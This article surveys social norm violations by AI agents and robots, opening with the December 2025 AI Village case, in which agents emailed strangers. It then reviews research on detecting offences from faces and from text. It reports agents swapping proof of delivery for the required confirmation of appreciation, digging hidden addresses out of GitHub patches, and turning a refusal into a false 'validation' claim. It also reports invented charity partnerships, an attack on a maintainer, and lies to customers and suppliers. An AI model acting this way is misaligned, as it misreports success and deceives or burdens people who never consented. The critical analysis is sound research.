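# Social norm violations by AI agents: detecting them, judging them and repairing them

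## What a social norm violation is, and a case that shows the difficulty

A social norm is a shared, mostly unwritten expectation about how one should behave in a situation. People apply these norms to machines as well as to each other. A chatbot, a robot or a software agent (a program that pursues a goal by itself, clicking, typing and sending messages on a computer) can do its task correctly and still offend someone by interrupting, presuming, pestering or misreading the occasion. Such behaviour is a social norm violation, or an offence for short. The recipient is the person affected, who may not be the agent's user. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent and can change or stop it. Recovery behaviour is everything an agent does after a possible offence, from noticing it to acting differently the next time. Engineers built most recovery methods for other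 problems, such as a misheard command or a dropped object, and it is uncertain how well those methods work for offences.

### The AI Village emails of December 2025

AI Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Language models from several companies each get a computer, an email account and a place in a shared group chat, and the staff set them a new goal every week or so. On 22 December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's page on that week, the opening message asked ten agents to do as many acts as they could by the end of the week, and specified that an act would count only once they had confirmation that somebody appreciated it.

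The agents mostly wrote unsolicited thank-you emails. On the first day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 to software developers, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. On 23 December, Haiku sent 31, Opus sent 12, and Claude Sonnet sent another 14 to craft bloggers. The running total of "verified acts" reached 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. AI Digest lists only one confirmed positive response, a warm note from Laurie Blake of the chair-caning business Caning Canada. Most recipients never answered, which the agents took as a good sign.

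These figures may be inaccurate, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the narrative and the page carries a warning about possible errors. The programmer Willison (2025) provides a partial check in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. He downloaded the transcripts behind the project's replay page and reconstructed the email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. At 18:37 UTC on 25 December, Opus had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. Six minutes later, it had typed a subject line and six paragraphs of praise and pressed Send. It then listed four pieces of evidence that the email had been sent: it had clicked the button, Gmail had displayed "Message sent", the email was at the top of the Sent folder,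 and the folder's count had gone from 58 to 59.

The operators had asked for confirmation of appreciation, but the agents substituted those proofs of delivery, which they could obtain every time without anyone's help.

The log and the other records of that day fit together fairly well. The email to Pike was the agent's third act of the day and the 59th email in its folder. In a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, started by a comment from suralind, another user copied the agent's closing entry for Christmas Day, which gives 17 acts and 73 sent emails, so both counts had risen by 14. The narrative's timing of the complaints is less reliable. In the narrative, Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, tells the agents at 18:10 that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replies "Stop" at the same time. But according to the log, the email to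 van Rossum went out at 18:28.

That slip matters a little because it bears on why the agents stopped. In the narrative, one agent cites the two complaints as proof that "Adam's new policy" was right, so it already knew of a policy when it wrote about them. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison on 26 December that the staff had changed the agents' instructions for that day's run to forbid unsolicited email, partly because of Pike's reaction. It looks as though the agents stopped because the operators changed the instructions in response to the complaints. A Hacker News user who was watching live reported that the agent answered van Rossum's "stop" with one more email, to apologise.

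### Why the case is hard

While the campaign was running, the agents recorded nothing that marked the emails as an offence. Recipients' silence did not lead them to reconsider, and an earlier episode suggests that even a plain refusal might not have. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts how, in the autumn, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, of which a few dozen reached a real address. The charity Heifer International replied to two of the agents and turned both down. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed their tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and the claim grew from email to email.

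People disagreed about how bad the December emails were. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Another recipient, Hickey, wrote in *Thanks AI!* that his email from Claude Haiku expressed "an emotion unfelt", and predicted that agents would make people suspicious of every message from someone not in the room with them. On Hacker News, one user saw "zero harm to anyone" and thought the email less bad than normal spam. Another thought it showed disdain for the recipient's time, because the sender has a machine do the writing but expects a human to do the reading. The user benatkin called it "a nice enough email"; someone replied that it would be scummy for a person to dig out an address its owner had not chosen to share, whatever the email said. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) expressed sympathy for Pike but noted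 that four decades earlier he had himself designed Mark V. Shaney, a program whose posts many readers of an online discussion group took for a person's.

We can't estimate from these comments how many people hold each view, because they come only from people who chose to comment. The critics objected to different things: the lost time, the empty thanks, the extracted address, the use of strangers in an experiment, and in some cases the AI industry as a whole. An apology for wasted time would not resolve most of these complaints.

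The remedy came from outside the agents. At 18:00 on 26 December, Binksmith told them not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They complied at once but began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, so 37 minutes later he told them not to send code or comments on GitHub either. Once told what they had done, the agents could explain it well, and they wrote an internal guide to kindness based on consent, with a decision tree. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge of social life in some form but did not apply it until a person pointed out the problem.

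Binksmith said that the reception was more negative than the operators would have predicted, and that they should probably have changed the instructions during the autumn campaign. Tekofsky's later review of the year, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, listed the thank-you emails among several events that had called for new guardrails. By June 2026 the staff had gone further than a written rule. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent that wants to contact a stranger must now submit the recipient and the text for approval, and the staff approve only messages that offer the recipient substantial value. They introduced this check because the agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it at all.

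### Norms and scripts

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. The two usually agree. For example, most people queue, and most people think one should. They differ for unsolicited email, which nearly everyone receives and hardly anyone approves of. When AI agents emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier about their security worries in September 2026, he remarked that he should not be surprised, as many humans do the same (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*).

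His remark suggests a possible cause. A language model learns from human text, which contains many examples of strangers writing to famous programmers but far fewer of the recipients' irritation, because recipients mostly keep it to themselves. A model could therefore learn to write such letters more readily than it learns that recipients dislike them. This explanation of the December emails is only a guess, but it is a reason not to take "people often do this" as evidence that conduct is acceptable.

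For the purposes of recovery, an offence is a breach of an injunctive norm, which is a norm about what people ought to do. An agent that wrote its status reports in rhyme would depart only from what people usually do, and most recipients would find it odd without feeling wronged.

Injunctive norms are hard to write down in advance, partly because people seldom spell them out until somebody breaks one. The novelist Robin Sloan spelled one out in May 2026, after a run of flattering machine-written messages. He wrote that cold emails are fine if they are either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal, but he condemned bots that flatter people while pretending to be their owners. The AI Village emails pass part of this test, because they named the model and told recipients they were dealing with an AI system. Sloan also complained that nobody wants to hear from someone's bot in the first place,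 and that complaint applies to these emails despite the disclosure.

A social script is the order of steps that people expect in a familiar situation. In a café, the customer waits, orders, pays and collects the drink, and the staff know when to speak and when to leave the customer alone. Robot researchers use scripts because they can observe whether a robot follows them. *Social Errors in Human-Robot Interaction* (Tian and Oviatt, 2019) describes an earlier definition from Manuel Giuliani's group, in which a norm violation is a deviation from the social script or the use of the wrong social signals. A robot that carries out a step at the wrong moment is one example. Such violations are common in video recordings of robot studies. The definition suits a robot bartender or receptionist, whose encounters follow a set course. It is less useful for the email to Pike, which closely followed the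 script of a thank-you letter. The email named his achievements, said what they meant and signed off politely. But a thank-you letter has a point because somebody was grateful and took the trouble to say so, and that was missing here.

### Offences and their neighbours

Designers need to distinguish social norm violations from technical failures, misunderstandings and serious moral wrongs, because they call for different responses. A technical failure is a fault in hardware, perception or execution. In a misunderstanding, the agent works properly but misinterprets a person's words or wishes. A serious moral wrong, such as deceit, theft or injury, does harm that goes beyond bad manners.

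Recent experiments by the start-up Andon Labs supply several examples from software agents. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reported that the company put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm in 2026, with instructions to make a profit and to be friendly and easygoing. According to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. That was a plain mistake about the task, and the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to laugh at. Mona's dealings with suppliers were a different kind of problem, and they appear in the table next to cases from other agents. The entries without a name are constructed examples.

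| | Chatbot | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm violation | Answers the news of a death with a cheerful list of tips on inheritance tax | Interrupts a person at a bad moment in a conversation, an example from Tian and Oviatt | Sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own wrong orders, in Willison's account of Mona |
| Technical failure | Breaks off in mid-sentence because a server has failed | Fails to register a spoken command in a noisy room, also from Tian and Oviatt | Spends most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it keeps misclicking, as Tekofsky reports |
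| Misunderstanding | Explains the programming language Java to someone planning a trip to the island | Clears away a plate when the person asked for it to be brought closer | Books a meeting for the wrong week after a request for "next Friday" |
| Serious moral wrong | Encourages a desperate user to harm himself | Films a patient undressing and passes the recording on | Promises customers refunds that it never pays and lies to suppliers about competitors' prices, in an earlier Andon Labs trial that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes |

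The borders are not sharp. Willison thought Mona's conduct towards suppliers was much worse than the email to Pike, because the suppliers had to work to fix her mistakes. The autumn emails from AI Village were unsolicited, which would have been an offence even if everything in them had been true. Most of them also contained false claims, including invented partnerships with charities, which brings them close to a serious wrong even though Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive. Willison argued that the project's staff had focused on these errors when the real problem was sending the emails to strangers without human review.

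Rules against serious wrongs do not cover lesser offences. One of the agents that wrote to Schneier said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 under three rules: it must not borrow its operator's identity, must not forge documents or get around identity checks, and must never claim to be human. An agent could obey all three of these sensible rules about deception and still write to a thousand strangers. It is also a mistake to treat a serious wrong as a lapse of manners. In early 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib who had rejected its code, and answering such an attack with only a polite apology would make that mistake.

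### Why a flawless performance can still offend

Tian and Oviatt divide robot errors by their effect on the person. A performance error lowers the person's view of the robot's intelligence and its competence at the task. A social error violates a social norm and lowers the person's view of the robot's social and emotional competence and of their relationship with it. They define that competence as the ability to notice and process social and emotional cues, and to choose and express a fitting response. In later work they defined social errors by the lowered view alone, which makes norm violations one part of a wider class, because a robot can seem socially inept without breaking any rule that people could name.

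They deliberately do not divide errors by cause. A technical failure can lead to a social error, as when a slow processor produces a long pause in a conversation. So can a design decision, such as a fixed rule for responding to emotions that ignores how much people differ. One episode can also be both kinds of error. For example, a robot that repeatedly misses a spoken command shows that it is bad at the task and irritates the user until the user gives up. An engineer who looks only for faulty components will find the pause and the missed command, but may never find an offence that no component caused.

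The 2019 paper was a research plan with no experiment of its own, so its distinction between the two kinds of error rests on other people's findings. Giuliani's group had found that people behave differently when a robot breaks a norm than when it has a technical fault, which is some reason to think the distinction is real for the people involved and not just convenient for researchers. In another study, people rated the severity of a domestic robot's erratic behaviour. Tian and Oviatt later sorted the scenarios and found both kinds of error among those rated severe. They also stress that two people can see the same act quite differently, depending on culture, mental health and circumstances.

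If an error is defined by its effect on someone's opinion, it can go undetected when an agent writes to a stranger, because the stranger may delete the message and say nothing. An offence therefore has to mean conduct that breaks an expectation, whether or not the recipient visibly reacts.

With that adjustment, the split describes the email to Pike quite exactly. The agent performed the task almost flawlessly. It found a working address, listed the right achievements, wrote clean prose and confirmed delivery. But a task description specifies what to accomplish and usually leaves out what the people affected are entitled to expect, so an agent can meet every requirement and still wrong someone. A much simpler program can do the same. One Hacker News user described reminders to wish his father a happy birthday. They have the right person and date, but his father has been dead for more than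 twelve years.

Greater skill can make norm violations worse. In the autumn, most of the AI Village agents' emails reached no one because the agents had invented the addresses, which spared the intended recipients. By December, Opus could extract real addresses from GitHub and had a routine for making sure each message was sent. These improvements put more unwanted email in front of real people, and the extraction of their addresses became a separate grievance.

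Recovery from an offence has six steps. The agent, or someone who oversees it, must notice that an offence may have happened, judge whether one did and how serious it was, and decide whether to respond. The remaining steps are to choose a repair, change the conduct that gave offence, and check whether the change has lasted and whether the recipient is better off.

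## Detecting an offence from faces, voices and movements

A robot that shares a room with the recipient can use evidence that the agents in AI Village lacked. Its cameras and microphones can record how the person reacts, and a change of face or voice may show that something has gone wrong even when the robot's own checks find no fault. This is useful because agents often miss their own offences, just as people miss some of their own errors. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) describes a diary study of everyday slips in which 15.6% of the 527 classifiable errors were discovered only because someone other than the person who made them noticed. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

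### From a face to an alert

Reaction-based detectors all work in roughly the same way. They record the person, reduce the recording to numbers called features, use a trained program called a classifier to label each short stretch of time, and apply a rule to turn the labels into a decision. The features may describe the direction of gaze, the loudness of the voice, the words, or the distances between points on the body and how fast they change. For the face, most systems use action units, which are individual muscle movements such as raising the cheeks or lowering the brows. The open-source program OpenFace estimates the strength of each action unit from ordinary video.

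In 2022 Stiber, Taylor and Huang, in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, published a design that is simple enough to follow from end to end:

1. Two cameras film the person at 30 frames a second, and OpenFace estimates the strength of 17 action units every third of a second. The system keeps the values from the camera with the clearer view of the face. If neither view is good enough, it records zeros.
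2. A small neural network takes the 17 numbers and labels that third of a second "error" or "no error". An "error" label counts for between 0.5 and 1, depending on the network's confidence, and a "no error" label counts for 0.
3. The system adds up the latest 11 values, which cover 3.67 seconds.
4. If the sum reaches 6, the system raises an alert. It then goes back to the earliest "error" label in the window to estimate when the reaction began.

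Adding up the labels prevents a twitch or a blink from raising an alert, but because no label counts for more than 1, an expression has to last at least two seconds to raise one. An expression that the network labels "error" with only 50% confidence can never raise an alert, however long it lasts, because 11 labels at 0.5 add up to 5.5, which is below the threshold. The two-second minimum did little harm in the original experiment, where the robot dropped a box and people's reactions lasted almost 12 seconds on average, but a wince at a tactless remark may be much shorter.

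### What people do when a robot breaks a norm

Before anyone builds a detector for offences, it would help to know whether people react to an offence as they do to a technical failure, such as a dropped box. The best source is still the founding study, *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015), which examined 201 videos from five experiments in Germany and Austria. In 129 of the videos, a robot bartender took orders for drinks. In the others, a robot built wooden toys with a partner, asked pedestrians for directions, or learned to move objects from a person who guided its arms.

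The team chose only videos with at least one error and found 578 error situations, which lasted 18 seconds on average and involved 137 people. They classed 427 as social norm violations and 151 as technical failures. In a typical norm violation, a robot asked for directions again after it had acknowledged the answer, or did not look at the person it was talking to. A robot losing hold of an object, for example, was a technical failure. Two coders marked the error situations, though they did not always agree on what counted as one.

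People mostly reacted with their heads and voices. The coders counted 1,279 head movements, 947 utterances and 484 facial expressions, 314 of them smiles. Hand gestures were less common, and only 21 were pointing gestures. The table gives the average number of each signal per error situation.

| Signal | Norm violation | Technical failure | Experimenter visible | Experimenter out of sight | In a group | Alone |
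|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Audible laugh | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Look at the robot's head | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Look at an object | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Look at the experimenter | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Sentence to the robot about the task | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

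People smiled a third less at norm violations than at technical failures, and laughed much less. They spoke to the robot more, repeated themselves more, and looked to the experimenter half as often. Giuliani and colleagues concluded that people try to resolve a norm violation by talking, whereas they recognise a technical failure and turn to someone who can fix it. In one video, the robot bartender kept asking a customer for his order while the customer's companion looked on, smiling and sometimes laughing. When the experimenter announced a system error, the robot went on asking, but the companion stopped smiling and watched the experimenter instead.

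The result is of limited use for detecting offences. The number of smiles varied so much between situations that the gap between 0.46 and 0.69 is only about a quarter of the usual spread, so a detector could infer very little from one smile about what kind of error has occurred. Many of the norm violations also held up the task. A customer whose robot asks for the order again has to repeat it, and the team pointed out that this alone would produce more speech. We therefore can't learn much from the study about offences that don't disrupt the task, such as serving the correct drink with a presumptuous remark.

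People also showed fewer non-verbal signals when no other human was watching. They laughed in about one in a hundred error situations when the experimenter was out of sight, compared with roughly one in five when the experimenter was visible. They also nodded, tilted their heads and leaned back less. People who were alone with the robot behaved similarly. The team inferred that people do not expect a robot to understand a smile or a nod. If so, many of the smiles in these videos were meant for the other humans in the room. This matters because many robots work with one person at a time, in a home or a hotel corridor.

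The size of the effect is uncertain because the tasks also differed. The experimenter was always in view at the robot bar and always hidden in the toy-building experiment, where people also had parts on the table to look at. Some signals became more common with the experimenter out of sight. People looked at the robot's head more than six times as often and raised their eyebrows twice as often. Gaze may therefore be a better signal than smiling for a robot that works alone with someone.

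The coders recorded signals only during error situations, so the study cannot show how often the same people smiled or looked around when nothing was wrong. That comparison matters because a detector has to tell the two situations apart.

### Detectors trained on visible failures

Stiber and colleagues compared people's reactions to robot errors with their reactions at ordinary moments. They had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta and then watch it drop one. Everyone noticed the drop, but two people showed no visible reaction, and two others reacted every time the arm picked something up. The team left these four out of the data used to train an error detector. For the other 19, the detector missed no drops, was about three seconds late, and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. It missed the drop for both people who had not reacted, and it raised two false alarms per trial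 for the two who reacted to every pickup. When five new people watched the arm sort pipes and make several kinds of mistake, the detector missed 0.27 errors per trial.

Detection was worse when people had something else to do. *On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) combined these recordings with others in which people cooked or assembled a table with a robot's help. Coders saw a reaction to about 80% of the 126 errors in the combined set. A larger network, trained on the whole set, missed 30.7% of the errors and raised 1.10 false alarms per trial. It missed fewer than 6% when people were only watching the arm, but 25% when they were cooking and 61% when they were assembling the table. A version trained only on people watching the arm missed 45% of the errors in the other two tasks.

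All of these errors were visible task failures: the arm dropped an object, missed it, put it in the wrong place or handed over the wrong one. It never interrupted or pestered anybody. The cooking recordings suggest that a detector trained on task failures could have difficulty recognising offences. Every cook received the same wrong ingredients, but the robot read the recipe aloud to half of them and the others had it only in writing. The cooks who listened to the robot took 5.5 seconds to react, compared with 2.5 for the readers, and the groups differed in 11 of the 17 action units. A classifier could tell the groups apart from the face alone with 92% accuracy. If a talking robot changes people's reactions to the same mistake this much, a detector trained on dropped boxes may well misread the reaction to an interruption.

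Severity probably affects people's reactions too. Stiber (2024), in *Flexible Robot Error Detection Using Natural Human Responses for Effective HRI*, mentions a seven-person study in which more severe errors drew faster and more intense reactions. The sample is too small to settle the point, but the result fits everyday experience. Many offences are mild, so they may draw slower and weaker reactions.

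A later robot responds to a possible reaction to an error by asking the person whether something is wrong. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) reports a live test with 28 people, half of whom worked with a comparison robot that relied entirely on them to report its errors. The new system looks for reactions in the person's face and remarks, using a language model to pick out remarks that might be a response to an error. If it detects a possible reaction while the robot's arm is moving or within three seconds of it moving, the arm pauses and the robot asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says that all is well, the detector becomes less sensitive for a while.

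The system found every error in two tasks, assembling a bench and packing boxes. But it found only 38.5% of the assembly errors and 53.8% of the packing errors from people's reactions alone, and people reported the rest aloud. Including those reports, the system was about two seconds faster than the robot that waited for people to complain. People also liked the robot's questions, even when nothing was wrong, and some took them as a sign that it was paying attention.

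These were again task failures, such as putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. The closest thing to a social error was a seven-second pause, which the team included because some people might not consider it an error. The check for recent movement suits an arm that can only go wrong by moving. A robot that offends by staring, talking too long or standing in a doorway may not have moved for some time, so the system would discard a correct alert. Asking is also harder to justify when the offence was an interruption, because the question would interrupt the person again.

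In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a different sensor, a neckband with two small infrared cameras pointing up at the wearer's chin and cheeks. A neural network reconstructed the whole face from these images as 52 measures of expression and three of head position, and a classifier then predicted whether the wearer was watching a failure. The team analysed data from 25 people, who each watched 30 short videos: ten of robots failing, ten of people failing and ten in which nothing went wrong.

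The neckband classifier was right 65.8% of the time for people it had not been trained on. Features that OpenFace extracted from an ordinary camera gave 60.6%, and raw video from that camera gave 51.5%. About 58% of the images were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten the raw video and come close to OpenFace. Accuracy with the neckband rose to 84.7% when the team trained a separate classifier for each wearer, using only 5% of that person's data. This suggests that fitting a detector to each person helps, but the gain may be smaller with new events, because the team picked the 5% at random and the training and test images probably came from the same clips.

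Parreira and colleagues open their paper by asking how humans recognise social missteps, but their videos showed events such as a robot falling over during a football match and a person crashing a lawnmower. The viewers were also bystanders, and someone who laughs at a falling robot on a screen may react quite differently to a robot that has just talked over them.

Even when failures are visible, results can be close to chance outside the laboratory. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that used webcam recordings of 45 people at home watching videos of failures. The organisers scored programs by macro F1, which averages performance on failures and on ordinary videos, so a program can't score well by always giving the more common answer. A perfect score is 1. The organisers' program scored 0.502, barely above chance, because it classified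 nearly everything as a failure. Three teams submitted valid entries, and each beat the organisers' program on at least one task.

### Detectors closer to social offences

The first competition in that series used errors much more like offences. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of a robot coach that led employees through well-being exercises at their workplace over four weeks. Of the 43 employees, 23 agreed to share their data, which came to 89 sessions and about 700 minutes. Two annotators marked when the coach made a mistake by interrupting, failing to respond or saying something that did not fit. Separately, they marked when the person looked confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable. A coach that interrupts people or says something that does not fit is breaking a norm, though some of the failures to respond may have had technical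 causes.

The organisers' program used facial expressions, voice and posture. It scored a macro F1 of 0.54 for the coach's mistakes and 0.57 for awkwardness, which the organisers describe as slightly above chance. Its accuracy for mistakes was 71%. A program that never reported a mistake would have been right 83% of the time, because the coach was making a mistake for only 17% of the time in the test recordings.

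A more basic difficulty is that the coach's mistakes and people's awkwardness often occurred at different times. Across all the recordings, the annotators marked 6,719 seconds of mistakes, 7,057 seconds of awkwardness and 11,417 seconds with at least one of the two, so both were present for 2,359 seconds. People therefore looked awkward during only about 35% of the time in which the coach was making a mistake, and about two-thirds of the awkward time did not coincide with a mistake. Some of the mismatch must come from delay, since people can go on looking uncomfortable after an interruption has ended. Even so, a program that recognised awkwardness perfectly would have been a poor detector of the coach's mistakes.

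The next competition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), moved to conversations in five kinds of task. According to Parreira and colleagues, it treated errors from the system's point of view and from the user's as separate problems. This separation is useful for detecting offences, because a robot can interrupt someone who does not mind, or annoy someone while working as designed.

In *Perceived Appropriateness*, Zhou (2025) tried to predict how appropriate people found a robot's movements in narrow spaces. This is a social judgement, since a robot can avoid a collision and still push past someone rudely. The predictions were 63% accurate without information about the person's emotions and attention, 68% when an algorithm estimated these, and 79% when participants reported them. Knowing a person's emotions and attention therefore helps to predict the judgement, but a robot in a corridor can't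 collect self-reports from everyone it passes, and the algorithm's estimates produced less than a third of the improvement that self-reports did.

### Why reactions mislead

The most realistic evidence on reactions comes from *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a coffee robot that was left in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter present. The study recorded 49 people in 39 visits, and people reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors (97.67%). These errors were task failures too, such as failing to pick up a capsule, forgetting the cup or not pressing the button. People had ordered a drink and could see that they were not getting it. They might react much less often to an offence that doesn't affect their drink.

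The team ran no detector. Coders marked the errors in the video and looked for reactions to them, so 97.67% is the share of errors that led to a reaction. A detector would have to infer errors from reactions, and the share of reactions that point to an error was evidently much lower. The coders also left out people who approached the robot but never ordered. That would be a serious omission in a study of offences, since people who dislike how a robot treats them may leave.

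A smile alone does not show that a robot has made an error. People smiled at 60% of the coffee robot's errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of the visits. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a visit lasted more than five minutes and gave people plenty of time to smile. A smile need not mean pleasure either. Giuliani and colleagues cite an experiment in which 90% of people smiled while filling in a deliberately frustrating web form. They suspected that their own participants were frustrated too, but had not asked them. According to Bremers and colleagues, people who watch someone break a convention tend to be amused, so an onlooker may smile at an offence that the recipient did not find funny.

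Other signals were more specific but less common. Grimaces accompanied 21% of the coffee robot's errors and did not occur at other times. Shocked expressions accompanied 23% of the errors and appeared in 3% of visits otherwise. People stepped in to help the robot after 44% of the errors, but this response has no obvious equivalent when the offence is a tactless remark.

Politeness can suppress a reaction, or at least keep people from voicing it. One participant in the 2025 test felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake and was relieved when it noticed by itself. Another had not planned to report the error because they doubted the robot could fix it. People who hesitate to mention a misplaced jar may be even more reluctant to mention rudeness, which is awkward to point out even to a machine.

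Reactions can also come late. People who watched the arm drop a pasta box reacted after half a second on average, while those who were cooking or building a table took four or five seconds. In the hallway, the average was 18.8 seconds, with a very wide spread, so a few people must have taken far longer. By then the robot may have done several other things, and a system that links each reaction to the latest action will link it to the wrong one. A robot that learns from these reactions could stop doing something nobody minded and keep doing what gave offence.

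Many reactions have nothing to do with an error. People in the hallway responded to their phones, to passers-by and to each other, and groups produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with one every ten minutes from people on their own. Some returning customers reacted because the robot had got something right that it had got wrong before ("oh it worked this time"). In the pasta and pipe recordings, every false alarm came from a reaction to some other action by the robot, often a correct one, and relief after a success could look much like dismay at a failure. Even a yawn can have many causes, so Bremers and colleagues advise robot designers to treat an expression as something that may correlate with an error and not to assign it a fixed meaning.

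### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a detector is much better than most of those above, catching 80% of offences and raising a false alarm in only 10% of the moments without one. Suppose also that 2% of all moments contain an offence. These figures are illustrative. In 1,000 moments, the detector catches 16 of the 20 offences and raises a false alarm in 98 of the other 980 moments. Of its 114 alerts, 16 are right, or about 14%.

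The general formula is

share of correct alerts = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of moments that contain an offence, s is the proportion of offences that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of other moments in which it raises a false alarm. When offences are rare, f matters far more than s. If the detector caught every offence, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%, even if the detector still missed a fifth of the offences.

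Test scores from recordings full of errors are a poor guide to how a detector will do in daily use. In the webcam competition, 87% of the test videos showed a failure, so a program that raised an alert every time would have been right 87% of the time. If offences occurred in 2% of moments, the same program would be right 2% of the time.

Outside the laboratory, a real detector may do even worse than the imaginary one, which raises about 35 false alarms an hour if each moment lasts ten seconds. The pasta-box detector raised 0.61 per trial, and its trials lasted little more than a minute, so it would raise roughly 30 an hour if the robot stayed that busy. But it was tested in a quiet laboratory, with people who had nothing to do but watch the arm, and after the team had excluded the two who reacted to everything.

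## Detecting an offence in text, or among people who never reply

A chatbot's operator usually sees only what the user types and clicks, not the user's face. An agent that sends email may get no response at all. The table lists six signals that can follow an offence in a text conversation, though all of them also have other common causes.

| Signal | After an offence | Without one |
|---|---|---|
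| Complaint | "Please stop calling me dear" | "That's wrong", about a mistaken answer |
| Low rating | The reply was condescending | The reply was slow, wrong, or correct but unwelcome |
| Rephrased request | The user wants the same help without the lecture | The chatbot misunderstood, or the user has thought of a better question |
| Shorter reply | The user has turned cold | The user is busy, or one word is enough |
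| Change of tone | The user drops "please" and "thanks" | The user is tired, or has pasted in an error message |
| Leaving | The user has had enough | The user has what they came for |

A complaint is the clearest signal because people can name the offence in it, but it also takes the most effort, and they seem to make less effort for a machine.

### People correct a machine less often

People in conversation stop to sort out a problem of hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026). These exchanges, called conversational repair, often begin with a question such as "What?" or "What do you mean by that?", so the speaker learns that something has gone wrong.

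Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, tested whether people ask such questions less often when they talk to a machine. They had 108 adults talk for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often answered with nonsense. About half the participants read Cleverbot's replies on a screen. The others sat opposite a woman who spoke the replies aloud as she heard them through a hidden earpiece. Only some participants in each group learned beforehand that a chatbot supplied the words. Everybody spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into the program, so participants in the text condition read replies as in ordinary chat but did not type their own messages.

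The researchers recorded whether participants responded to each of Cleverbot's 3,612 turns by starting a repair. The odds that they did were 32% lower when the replies appeared on a screen, and 41% lower when participants knew that the words came from a chatbot. For someone in both conditions, the combined estimates give odds about half those for someone who believed they were talking to a person face to face.

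The transcripts in Corti's (2015) thesis, *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, which contains the study, include cases in which people did not challenge an obvious problem in the conversation. One participant, who was reading replies on the screen, asked about a strike on the London Underground, got a sentence about a celestial being and divine intervention, and replied, "Fair enough."

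A chatbot that openly identifies itself as one works in the condition where people volunteered the fewest corrections. If a friend mistook a joke for a cry for help and replied with a helpline number, they would hear "What? I was joking" and could apologise at once. A chatbot that made the same mistake may get "ok" and a change of subject, just as it would if the reply had been welcome, so its log contains nothing to learn from. Concealing that it is a chatbot might bring back some of the corrections, but it would be deceptive.

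The experiment measured responses to misunderstandings, and people may respond differently to offences. They may see even less point in reproaching a machine than in asking it what it meant. But *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people express negative emotions more readily to a machine. Cleverbot was also poor at conversation, and Corti and Gillespie suggest that their result may not last if people come to expect more of machines.

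When Cleverbot asked for clarification, participants tried to provide it about 84% of the time. Neither the screen nor the knowledge that Cleverbot was a chatbot made a significant difference, but with only 210 such requests, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result still suggests that people who don't volunteer a correction may give one when asked.

### How often users show dissatisfaction, and how well models recognise it

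Estimates of how often users show dissatisfaction range from under 1% of messages to more than half, depending mainly on what researchers count. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns. A language model classified the tone of about 7% of the turns as negative and 1% as positive.

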